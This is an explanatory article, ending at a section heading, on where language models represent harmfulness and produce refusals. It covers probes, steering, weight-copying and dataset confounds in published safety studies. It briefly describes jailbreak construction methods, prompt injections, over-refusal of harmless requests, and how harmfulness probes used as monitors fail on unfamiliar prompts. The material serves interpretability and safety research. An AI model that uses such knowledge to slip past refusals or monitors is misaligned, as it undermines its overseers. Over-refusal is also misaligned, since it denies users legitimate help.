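# Embedding, hidden layers and prediction layer: where language models represent harmfulness and produce refusals

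## The three parts of a language model and what it means to locate a behaviour

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of text. To write a chat assistant's reply, software repeatedly picks a piece according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers train assistants to decline some requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions, and to answer the rest. Researchers have studied these networks to find at what stage of the computation they start to represent dangerous requests differently from harmless ones, and when a refusal becomes the likely reply.

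Asking where a behaviour arises in a language model assumes that the model has stages, and the standard design does. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced this design, called the Transformer, for machine translation. The original version had one stack of layers for the source sentence (the encoder) and another for the translation (the decoder). Chat models keep only the decoder, a form that *The Life of a Token* (2026) still describes as the dominant backbone of language models.

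A decoder-only model is a chain. An embedding layer $E$ turns pieces of text into vectors, hidden layers $H_1$ to $H_L$ revise those vectors one after another, and a prediction layer $P$ turns the last vector into probabilities:

$$p(\text{next token}\mid x) = P\big(H_L(\cdots H_2(H_1(E(x)))\cdots)\big)$$

The number of hidden layers $L$ varies with model size. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), a study of harmful requests in several languages, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with 28 layers and Aya-Expanse-8B with 32. To compare such models, researchers often give depth as a fraction, so that layer 14 of 28 and layer 16 of 32 both lie at 0.5. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift a reported layer by one. A few recent models mix different kinds of layers, but most safety experiments so far used the standard stack.

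### What each part computes

Before the network runs, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens: words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Vaswani and colleagues had about 37,000 of them for English and German. The embedding layer is a table with one row per token, and it looks up the row for each token $x_t$ in the text:

$$h_t^0 = W_E[x_t]$$

The embedding row for "kill" is the same in "kill a process" and "kill a neighbour", because the lookup does not depend on the surrounding words. The original Transformer also added a vector for the token's position in the text. Llama, Qwen and most other current models encode position later, in the attention computation.

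The hidden state $h_t^\ell$ is the vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$. Within a model, every hidden state has the same width: 512 numbers in the original Transformer, 3,584 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4,096 in Aya-Expanse-8B.

Each hidden layer updates the state in two steps, first with an attention sub-block and then with a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. In the notation of *Topological Steering* (2026), lightly adapted:

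$$\tilde h_t^{\ell} = h_t^{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{1:T}^{\ell-1})\big)_t$$

$$h_t^{\ell} = \tilde h_t^{\ell} + \mathrm{MLP}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(\tilde h_t^{\ell})\big)$$

Attention moves information between positions. The sub-block multiplies each state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the query at one position against the keys at the others, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values:

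$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the width of the keys, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. The mask $M$ is minus infinity wherever a position would draw on a later one, which makes those attention weights zero. A token can therefore receive information only from itself and earlier tokens, which is called causal attention. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel (eight in the original Transformer).

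The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's state by a matrix to get a wider vector, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return it to the original width. Vaswani and colleagues wrote this as $\max(0, xW_1 + b_1)W_2 + b_2$, with an inner width of 2,048. Newer models use a somewhat different function in the middle, but the MLP has the same role.

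The plus signs in the two update equations are the residual connections. A sub-block never replaces the state, it adds something to it. If $a_t^\ell$ and $m_t^\ell$ stand for what the attention and the MLP of layer $\ell$ add, the state after the last layer is simply a sum:

$$h_t^L = h_t^0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big(a_t^\ell + m_t^\ell\big)$$

So whatever an early layer adds stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it. This is largely why it makes sense to expect a signal found at one layer to appear in later ones.

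$\mathrm{Norm}$ rescales a vector to a standard size before it enters a sub-block. The original Transformer normalised after the addition, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists Llama, GPT-3 and Mistral among the models that normalise before the sub-block, and some newer designs also normalise the sub-block's output. Papers on safety often leave normalisation out of their formulas. This is harmless as shorthand, but it hides the fact that doubling a whole state makes almost no difference to the next sub-block's input, because the rescaling cancels it. A component's influence therefore depends on its size relative to the rest of the state.

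At the end, the prediction layer takes the state at the last position, normalises it once more and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ with one column per token in the vocabulary. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) gives this step as $\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(X^{(L)})W_U$, and a softmax over the resulting scores yields the probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(h_T^L)\,W_U\big)$$

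Vaswani and colleagues call their layers "identical", meaning that they have the same structure and vector width. Each layer still has its own attention and MLP weights, learned in training, and any difference between what layer 5 and layer 25 do comes from those weights.

Most experiments on depth rely on how the layers are designed. Every layer takes in and gives out vectors of the same width, so a researcher can compare the state after layer 5 with the state after layer 25, or apply the prediction layer to either of them (the intermediate readout, also known as the logit lens). Each layer also has its own weights and only adds to the state, so a researcher can multiply one layer's weights by 1.2, hold them fixed while the rest of the network trains, or swap in the weights of the same layer from a sister model, and the model still runs. However, the design does not guarantee that a direction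 associated with harmful requests at layer 9 is also associated with them at layer 20, so researchers have to measure this.

### The prompt, and two positions in it

The software always puts the user's words into a chat template before passing them to a chat model. The template adds fixed tokens that mark where the user's turn begins and ends and where the reply should start. Llama-2-chat, for example, uses one marker to open the user's turn and another to close it.

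*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares two positions in this framed text. The last instruction token is the final token of the user's words. The final prompt position is the last token of the whole input, usually part of the template, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from there. Under causal attention, both positions can receive information from the entire request, but only the final prompt position can also receive information from the template tokens after the request.

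The two positions also differ at the embedding layer. Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* that the final prompt position holds the same template token whatever the user wrote, so the embedding layer gives it the same vector for malicious and normal requests. Any difference between two requests at that position must therefore come through attention. The last instruction token may be a question mark or the word that makes the request alarming, so its embedding can already differ between requests.

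### Refusal and its two failures

Language models are trained in two phases. Pretraining on large text collections gives a base model its command of language and general knowledge. Post-training then shapes how the model responds to people, and developers do this by showing it examples of good replies or rewarding the replies that people prefer. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), post-training largely determines whether and when a model refuses. Safety training is the part of post-training that concerns harmful requests, and a model that has gone through it is called an aligned model. Safety training can be small. The developers of RealSafe-R1-7B, one of the models examined in that paper, used about 15,000 examples, of which roughly 10,000 were direct harmful queries and 5,000 were jailbreak prompts.

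An aligned model can fail by over-refusal, where it refuses a harmless request such as "How to kill a Python process", often because of one alarming word. It can also fail by answering a jailbreak prompt, which is a harmful request that someone has reworded or extended to avoid a refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tested three ways of building jailbreak prompts: appending a string of tokens found by an optimisation procedure, rephrasing the request persuasively, and inserting it into a prepared script.

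The first word of a reply matters because every later word has to follow from it. *EEG-Defender* (Zhao, Dou and Huang, 2024) notes that refusals start with an apology or a disclaimer, while helpful answers tend to start with an affirmation. Many studies therefore concentrate on the final prompt position, where the model predicts the first word, and many count refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

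### A model with two layers

An invented model small enough to compute by hand illustrates the three parts. It has hidden states of two numbers, two hidden layers, no normalisation and a vocabulary of two words. The example follows only the final position of two prompts, one harmful and one harmless. Both prompts end in the same template token, so the hidden state at that position starts as (1, 0) for both.

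Layer 1 attends to the user's words. If it detects a harmful request, it adds (0, 1) to the state; otherwise it adds nothing. Layer 2 uses only the state it receives. It adds (0, 1) if the state's second number is above zero and (0, −1) if not. The prediction layer holds one vector per word, (1, −1) for "Sure" and (0, 1) for "Sorry". It scores each word by multiplying each number in the state by the matching number in the word's vector and adding the results.

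| Prompt | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | Score of "Sure" | Score of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Harmless | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0.05 |

For the harmful prompt the last column is $e^{2}/(e^{2}+e^{-1})$, which is about 0.95. The harmless prompt reverses the scores and gets about 0.05.

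You could reasonably say that the refusal in this model happens at any of three places. The prompts first differ after layer 1, layer 2 triples the gap between them from 1 to 3, and the words "Sure" and "Sorry" enter only with the prediction layer. Research papers make a similar choice when they report that a certain layer "encodes harmfulness".

### Three meanings of "layer k encodes harmfulness"

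A statement that locates a behaviour such as refusal in layer $k$ can mean that a researcher can read harmfulness from the states at that layer, that changing those states changes what the model does, or that the layer contains the weights that safety training altered and that produce the refusal. Each claim needs its own test, and a result for one is weak evidence for the others. All the tests need access to the network's internals, so outside researchers run them on open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Many of these models have only 4 to 9 billion parameters, and it is an assumption that the results carry over to the much larger commercial systems.

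**Reading.** The usual tool is a probe: a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states from a network whose weights stay fixed. *NeuroBreak* (2025) uses the common logistic form,

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h + b)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$. One fits a separate probe at every layer and plots accuracy against depth. In the two-layer model, a probe at the final prompt position can do no better than chance on the embedding and is perfect after layer 1.

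A probe measures how easily a simple classifier can extract information from a model's internal state. In a strict sense, the information is nearly always there. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that in a decoder-only model with random initial weights and ordinary gradient training, two different prompts give different final states at the last position with probability one. They also searched six language models for different prompts that shared a final state, and found none in billions of comparisons. If the final state identifies the whole prompt, it fixes everything about the prompt, including its harmfulness. The probe's result is still worth knowing, since the later layers also have to extract the information somehow, but it depends on the kind of probe and the prompts used to train it.

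The prompts used to train and test a probe are the bigger concern. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to separate one collection of harmful questions from ordinary instructions. The probes were 99.4% accurate on held-out questions from the same collections, but only 15.2% accurate on AdvBench, a different collection of harmful requests, most of which they classified as harmless. They had evidently learned something about the phrasing of their training questions. The choice of harmless prompts also affects which layer seems best. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* found that the best layer for reading harmfulness came substantially later when the harmless prompts were hard to tell from the harmful ones. A fair test of whether harmfulness can be read from a layer therefore needs prompts from collections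 the probe was not trained on, and harmless prompts worded like the harmful ones.

**Changing.** For a causal claim one has to intervene. The standard intervention uses a direction, a vector in hidden-state space, which researchers usually get by averaging the states for two groups of prompts and subtracting:

$$v^{\ell} = \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}} - \mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}$$

In steering, researchers add this vector to the states at layer $\ell$ while the model runs and observe how the output changes. The new state is $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. After layer 1 of the invented model, the direction is (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1). When it is added to the harmless prompt's state, layer 2 receives (1, 1) and adds (0, 1), and the probability of "Sorry" rises from 0.05 to 0.95. This tests whether the direction is enough to produce a refusal. Researchers can also remove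 the direction from the states of a harmful prompt to test whether the refusal depends on it. Both experiments need a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because a large enough change in any direction will disturb a model.

Reading a signal accurately from a model's activations does not guarantee control over the model's behaviour. *Representation Without Control* (2026) found a signal in Gemma for whether a gain or loss was already realised. A direction at layer 18 detected it even on new prompts, but steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices about risk. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested three models that handle text, images and audio, and found that the best layer for reading was 7, 10 and 9 layers away from the best layer for steering. The study had set two criteria in advance, either of which would be enough to show a dissociation,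 and only the distance criterion was met. Reading accuracy and steering effect still correlated across layers at 0.36 to 0.55, which is too weak to use one as a substitute for the other.

Unlike those two studies, *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026) concerns refusal. It reports a similar split in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small model for images and text. Steering in the early vision layers could both induce and suppress refusal. In deeper layers, harmful and harmless inputs remained separable, but the states responded more to changes in their overall size than to a push along a direction.

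A failed intervention is hard to interpret, too. In *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax, steering along a probe's direction had no effect at any strength. Activation patching, which replaces the whole hidden state for one sentence with the state for another, did have an effect at particular layers. Steering alone would have led to the conclusion that the layer plays no causal role. So a negative result shows only that one intervention failed at one layer, and it takes repeated failures with different interventions to begin to suggest that the layer has no such role.

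Neither reading a model's hidden states nor steering them shows which weights safety training changed. The state after layer 12 depends on the weights of all of the first twelve layers, and steering at layer 12 works only through the layers after it. Li and colleagues compared three aligned models with their base versions. In the aligned models, the hidden states of a normal and a malicious request diverged more in the middle layers than those of two normal requests. They found no such gap in the base models, and they conclude that the middle layers' role is a result of alignment. The comparison shows that training changed something, but it cannot by itself show that the change is in the layer where the gap appears, because a changed weight in an earlier layer could produce the same gap.

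Suppose that before safety training, the invented model had the same layer 1 as above, but its layer 2 always added (0, −1). The harmful prompt then ends at (1, 0), "Sorry" gets a probability of 0.27, and the model answers. A probe after layer 1 still identifies harmful prompts perfectly. Steering there with (0, 1) raises the probability of "Sorry" for the harmless prompt from 0.05 to 0.27, which is not enough to make the model refuse. Safety training then changes only the rule in layer 2, although harmfulness was already readable after layer 1.

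Locating a behaviour without knowing the rules behind it requires experimenting with the model's weights. Zong and colleagues copy selected weights from an aligned model into a base model of the same architecture and count how often the resulting hybrid refuses. They use only harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses and the base model answers, so a refusal from the hybrid is evidence that the copied weights caused it. This tests whether those weights are enough to make the base model refuse. Copying base weights into the aligned model would test whether refusal depends on the weights they replace. Li and colleagues work within a single aligned model. They scale the weights of a run of layers up or down and measure how refusals change. In a separate experiment, they freeze those layers during further training to see whether the model still refuses afterwards.

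## The embedding layer: what words alone reveal about a harmful request

At the final prompt position, every request starts from the same template vector, so nothing there can separate harmful requests from harmless ones until attention brings in the user's words. The words are available at the earlier positions, however, and one can pool them by averaging the embeddings of the whole prompt. Let $c_v(x)$ be the number of times token $v$ occurs in a prompt $x$ of $T$ tokens. A linear probe with weights $w$ then gives the prompt the score

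$$w\cdot\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}W_E[x_t]=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{v}c_v(x)\,\big(w\cdot W_E[v]\big)$$

Each token in the vocabulary has a fixed score, $w\cdot W_E[v]$, and the probe averages the scores of the tokens in the prompt. This makes it a word-counting classifier that can also generalize to related words. Tokens with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings, so a probe trained on prompts about bombs may also give "grenade" a high score, which a plain word counter cannot do. Both classifiers ignore word order, so each gives the same score to "How can I help a victim hide from a stalker?" and "How can I help a stalker hide from a victim?", which contain the same words.

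A benchmark may contain few pairs of harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording. If its harmful prompts mention bombs and malware while its harmless ones mention recipes and holidays, counting words is enough to tell them apart, and a probe on a deep layer may reach high accuracy because of the same difference in vocabulary.

### How probes fail on unfamiliar prompts

Wang and colleagues tested how far surface features of this kind explain the success of probes. In seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, they trained a classifier on the last-layer state of each prompt's last token. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate in every test on held-out prompts from the same collections.

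The poor result on AdvBench for Llama-3.1-8B was typical. Across the seven models and both training sets, the probes correctly classified between 0.4% and 43.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, and between 0% and 30.5% of those in HarmBench. They did much better on Dolly, a set of harmless instructions not used in training, with 79% to 95% correct. Larger model size did not help. With BeaverTailsEval as the harmful training set, the probes correctly classified 41.7% of AdvBench requests for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 16.7% for the 70-billion-parameter one.

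What the probes had learned made them less accurate on new data than random guessing, which would have been right half the time. A likely reason is that the harmful training prompts were mostly questions, whereas AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of instructions.

Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers on the text to test how well words alone separate harmful from harmless prompts. These classifiers count how often each word, or each sequence of two or three words, occurs in harmful and in harmless training prompts, then add up the evidence from the words in a new prompt. Their accuracy on familiar data ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and was mostly above 0.95. Wording is therefore enough to sort the prompts in these benchmarks, but this does not show that the probes relied on it.

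GPT-4o replaced the harmful content in the prompts with something harmless while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original test data classified only 8% to 37% of the altered prompts as harmless. Accuracy rose to between 83% and 100% when GPT-4o then rephrased the same harmless content, so a harmful-sounding sentence frame was evidently enough to trigger these probes even without harmful content.

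Alarming words could also trigger them. The false-alarm rate was 40% to 80% on the harmless prompts in XSTest, a test set for over-refusal with questions such as "How to kill a Python process".

A weakness of the bread test is that some of the altered prompts are barely English. GPT-4o was instructed to choose replacements that sound or look like the original word, and was given "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as an example. A model might well represent a garbled version of "launder money" much like the original, so the recovery after rephrasing could partly come from removing the garbled wording.

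Wang and colleagues also compared three depths, using BeaverTailsEval and Alpaca as training data. Their "first" layer is the first hidden layer after the embedding, so its output already includes one round of attention. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy on familiar data, then on AdvBench.

| Model | First hidden layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | 94.2 / 24.0 | 99.7 / 38.4 | 99.6 / 34.2 |
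| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 97.9 / 23.3 | 99.6 / 31.7 | 99.5 / 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 97.1 / 32.5 | 99.9 / 46.0 | 99.6 / 43.4 |

Probes thus need only a single hidden layer to reach 94% to 98% on familiar data, which leaves little room for improvement in later layers. On AdvBench, probes on the middle layer score 8 to 14 points higher than probes on the first, but probes at every layer still miss more than half of the requests. Wang and colleagues take the similar failure at all depths as further support for their view that the probes learn superficial patterns. The failures could also be similar because all the probes were trained on the same prompts, in which phrasing and harmfulness went together.

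### Whether the model lacks the signal

A probe can fail in this way even if the hidden state encodes harmfulness perfectly. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is 3 for a question and −3 for an instruction, and the second is 1 for a harmful request and −1 for a harmless one. If the training data contain only harmful questions (3, 1) and harmless instructions (−3, −1), the harmful average minus the harmless average is (6, 2), which the probe uses as its direction. A harmful instruction (−3, 1) then scores 6 × (−3) + 2 × 1 = −16, so the probe classifies every harmful instruction as harmless, even though the second number is always 1. If harmful instructions and harmless questions are added in equal numbers, the first number averages to zero in both classes, the direction becomes (0, 2), and the probe classifies every request correctly.

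So the study shows what probes learned from confounded data, but it doesn't show that the models have no representation of harmfulness. Wang and colleagues themselves attribute the failure to the probes. When they asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts and for at least 99.8% of the harmless prompts. The models can therefore work out harmfulness when asked, but this doesn't establish that they do so while reading an ordinary request, because the question itself may trigger the computation.

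Probes trained on different data give better evidence on that point. The probes in *Before the Last Token* (2026) also read the final prompt token, but they were trained on prompts from SorryBench. Across three models, they detected 99.2% to 99.8% of AdvBench and 96.2% to 100% of HarmBench. These figures cover only harmful prompts, so a probe with many false alarms could reach them too. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the hidden states lack the information. The same probes missed a substantial fraction of the SorryBench requests when jailbreak templates surrounded them.

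### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

If easy harmless prompts let a probe succeed on vocabulary or phrasing, harder ones should make a better test. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* compared an easy test, AdvBench against Alpaca, with a hard one that uses XSTest's 250 harmless prompts and their 200 harmful counterparts. (The paper once calls the 200 harmful prompts safe, apparently by mistake.) The probes read the final prompt position and are scored by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

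In English, the hard prompts made almost no difference to the probes' scores. AUROC fell from 1.000 to 0.997 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and reached 0.998 in Aya-Expanse-8B. Wang and colleagues' probes made errors on XSTest, but unlike these probes, they had not been trained on it. The best layer moved from 13 to 23 in Qwen and from 3 to 20 in Aya. With scores this close to 1, several layers may have been nearly tied, so the shift towards later layers is more reliable than the exact layer numbers.

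The study tested how well prompt length alone separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Length scored 0.688 on the easy test and 0.534 on the hard one. The study did not run the same check for words, and "Python process" is a fairly good hint that a prompt about killing is harmless. Vocabulary could therefore still explain part of the English result on XSTest.

The researchers machine-translated the prompts into nine languages and applied the English-trained probe, which did worse in some of them. In Qwen, its score on the hard test stayed at 0.99 for French and Spanish but fell to 0.786 for Swahili, 0.791 for Telugu and 0.561 for Amharic. Those last three had scored at least 0.977 on the easy test. The paper concludes that the harmfulness representation itself degrades in these languages. That goes somewhat beyond the experiment, since the researchers trained no probe on Telugu or Amharic,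 and the model might represent harmfulness in those languages along another direction.

Part of the probe's loss across languages may begin at the embedding layer. Qwen's tokeniser needs about eight Telugu tokens for each word of the English original. The embedding of such a small fragment can carry little of a word's meaning, so the hidden layers have to assemble that meaning first. Across the nine languages, heavier fragmentation went with larger losses (correlations of 0.59 in Qwen and 0.72 in Aya, only the second statistically significant). Hindi is an exception, since Qwen uses more than five tokens per English word but the probe lost only 0.069.

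*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) used more closely matched pairs of requests, with the same topic and a similar form, such as deploying malware and analysing it during an authorised investigation. Language models drafted the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one. The main test had 70 pairs and five models, two of them community versions with altered refusal behaviour. The probe was a direction derived from 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. For comparison, Schwarz trained text-only classifiers on the same prompts using TF-IDF, which counts words or character sequences and gives rare ones more weight.

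| Classifier | Training data | AUROC on broad test | AUROC on 70 matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.996–0.999 | 0.701–0.860 |
| Words | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.976 | 0.535 |
| Characters | AdvBench and Alpaca | 0.987 | 0.567 |
| Hidden states | Matched pairs | – | 0.980–0.995 |

Word and character counts did almost as well as hidden states on the broad test but fell nearly to chance on the matched pairs. Hidden states also did worse on the matched pairs but still did clearly better than the counts, so the direction from AdvBench and Alpaca had picked up something beyond vocabulary. Training on matched pairs restored almost perfect separation in the three models tested, so the earlier direction had captured only part of the relevant information in their hidden states.

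Text-only classifiers trained on matched pairs also recovered accuracy, reaching between 0.865 and 0.955 across four sets of pairs, and on the 70 main pairs the hidden states gave no measurable gain over them. The recovered accuracy is therefore not enough to show an abstract sense of harm. Presumably words such as "authorised" still distinguish the harmless request from the harmful one when both are on the same topic.

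Testing on XSTest alone would have revealed little of the problem. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests in the broad data. At these thresholds, the probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, but 69% to 99% of the harmless requests in the matched pairs.

### Leaving out whole datasets

A probe can also learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included ordinary requests, jailbreak prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that an AI system processes, such as an email. Several datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so recognising that a prompt came from one of these was enough to label it correctly. A classifier on the last-layer states of Llama-3.1-8B identified the dataset 89.1% of the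 time.

Fomin therefore trained each probe on all datasets except one and tested it on the one left out. For Llama, AUROC was 0.996 under the usual random split and 0.912 under this procedure. Across four models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points. With so many sources in the training data, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of AdvBench, far more than any of Wang and colleagues' probes, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. Reading HarmBench at the final prompt position instead of the last user token raised that figure to 65%.

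Removing the directions that identify datasets lowered accuracy on unseen datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing the same number of random directions changed almost nothing. Some of the information that identifies a dataset therefore seems to overlap with the information that identifies an attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tried closed the gap.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, recovered some of the loss by appending a short instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign and placing the probe on the instruction's last token. For Llama-3.1-8B, this raised mean AUROC over nine unseen datasets with malicious prompts from 0.898 to 0.936, and AUROC on HarmBench from 0.809 to 0.911. Asking the model to choose between the meaningless labels A and B gave almost the same mean, 0.934, while asking it to read carefully gave 0.893.

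The added tokens, like those of the template, are the same for every request, so the improvement must come from what the hidden layers do at those positions. The A/B result shows that the improvement does not depend on the word "malicious". The gain was similar for Gemma-4-12B but under one point for Qwen3.5-9B, which had less room to improve. The class names did matter when false alarms were limited to 1%. At that limit, "malicious" and "benign" raised Llama's detection rate by about 20 points, whereas A and B lowered it by 8. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe measures true harmfulness.

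### Changing the embeddings and leaving the layers alone

The experiments so far read hidden states or text. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, intervene at the embedding layer itself. They adjust the vectors of a particular prompt before the first hidden layer and leave all the model's weights unchanged. Let $X$ be the matrix of the prompt's embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ the harmfulness of the resulting reply, as scored from 0 to 1 by OpenAI's moderation service. The method adds $N$ random matrices $U_i$, each scaled by a small number $\mu$, observes how the score changes, and takes a step of size $\eta$ in the direction that seems to lower it:

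$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i,\qquad X\leftarrow X-\eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}$$

It repeats this up to ten times and stops when the score falls below 0.1. A rule also keeps the new embeddings close in direction to the original ones. The changes are small enough that each new embedding is still nearest to its original token, so the prompt decodes to the same words.

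Before the adjustment, 218 of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts drew a reply from Llama-3.1-8B that the moderation service flagged. Afterward none did, and a single step was usually enough. The method also removed every flagged reply in three other models, but in Gemma 3-1B it only reduced them from 278 to 59. Saglam and Kalogerias attribute the remaining flagged replies to the model's small embeddings or weaker safety training.

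Whether a model gives a dangerous reply can depend on differences in the embeddings that are too small to change any word. This does not show that the embedding layer represents harmfulness, because the method chooses how to alter the embeddings by running the whole model and scoring the reply, and the unchanged hidden layers turn the slightly different input into a safer output. The altered vectors are also not in the embedding table, so no text that a user types could produce them.

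There is also little sign of a special "safe" direction among the embeddings. For Llama, the method worked about equally well with $N=1$, where each step follows or reverses one random direction. A defence called RESTA, which adds random noise to the embeddings and combines several replies, still left 199 of the 218 flagged. But RESTA does not repeat its process until the moderation score is low, so random steps with the method's stopping rule would be a fairer comparison. A second judge would also help, because the same service guides the search and measures its success.

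### Checks for a claim about a deeper layer

Before reporting that harmfulness becomes readable at layer 12, researchers should check how well a classifier can detect it from the text of the same prompts alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) trains separate classifiers on single words, on words plus adjacent pairs, on sequences of three to five characters and on length. It uses the same data splits as for the probe and takes the best classifier as the baseline. On XSTest, the character classifier did best. If the baseline matches the probe, the test cannot support a claim about internal representations. *ObserverBench* (2026) rejected one of its own safety tests for this reason, because a classifier using word counts did as well as a probe, even on a topic left out of training.

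A probe on the embedding layer is a closer comparison, since it uses the model's own vectors. *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space* (2026) includes such a baseline in a study of grammar. To classify a whole request, the probe has to pool the embeddings of the user's words. The hard-negative study included the embedding layer, but at the final prompt position, where the vector is the same for every prompt, so a score of 0.5 there doesn't measure how much the words reveal. If a probe at layer 12 beats a probe on the pooled embeddings for the same prompts, the difference is evidence of what the hidden layers have added, such as the distinction between hiding from a stalker and hiding a stalker.

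Schwarz's results show that matched prompts belong in the training data as well as the test data. Both members of a pair should go in the same set. It also helps if telltale words appear in only one of the two sets. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word-count baselines did well on some standard safety benchmarks, particularly when training and test prompts shared distinctive keywords, but did much worse when the researchers held those keywords out.

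The last check is to test the probe on data that was not used to train it or to choose the layer and threshold. One such dataset is not enough. Fomin's procedure detected 98.9% of one set of prompt injections in Llama-3.1-8B but none of the same set in Qwen-3.5-2B. Detection rates on harmful collections such as AdvBench should also be reported with the false-alarm rate on similar harmless prompts, because a probe that flags every prompt detects 100% of the harmful ones.

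## Reading harmfulness from each hidden layer

Researchers look for the depth at which a model comes to represent harmfulness by repeating the same reading test at every hidden layer and plotting the score against depth. Some published curves peak in the middle layers, some peak at the last layer, and others are almost flat. Much of this variation comes from differences in what each study used its probes to distinguish and how it scored them.

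### How to plot a layer profile

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) used the standard procedure to find where four small chat models represent that a social-media post is about self-harm. They ran 400 posts from one dataset and 600 from another, half of them about self-harm, through each model and saved the hidden state at the last token after every layer. For Gemma-3-4B, this gives 34 vectors per post, each with 2,560 numbers.

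They then fitted one logistic probe per layer. If $\hat y_i^{\ell}$ is the probability of self-harm that the probe at layer $\ell$ gives to post $i$, training picks the weights $w^{\ell}$ and the offset that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[y_i\log\hat y_i^{\ell}+(1-y_i)\log(1-\hat y_i^{\ell})\Big]+\lambda\lVert w^{\ell}\rVert^2$$

The label $y_i$ is 1 for a self-harm post and 0 for any other. The first term grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label, and the second term penalises large weights.

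With a few hundred posts and more than a thousand numbers per state, a linear probe can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones, so it has to be tested on posts it was not trained on. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros split the posts into five parts, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been the test set. The average of the five scores is that layer's point on the curve.

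A simpler method measures how far each state lies along the difference-of-means direction. It ignores how much states vary within each class. Linear discriminant analysis, which Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, use at every layer, corrects for this with the within-class covariance matrix $S_W$:

$$v^{\ell}\propto (S_W^{\ell})^{-1}\big(\mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}}-\mu^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}\big)$$

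The correction can matter a lot. Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers. The class averages differ by 2 in the first number and by 1 in the second, and the standard deviations within each class are 4 and 0.5. The difference of means points mostly along the noisy first number, and separates the classes by only 0.62 standard deviations. Discriminant analysis relies almost entirely on the second number and separates them by 2.06. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, AUROC is 0.67 with the first method and 0.93 with the second.

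### Where the published profiles peak

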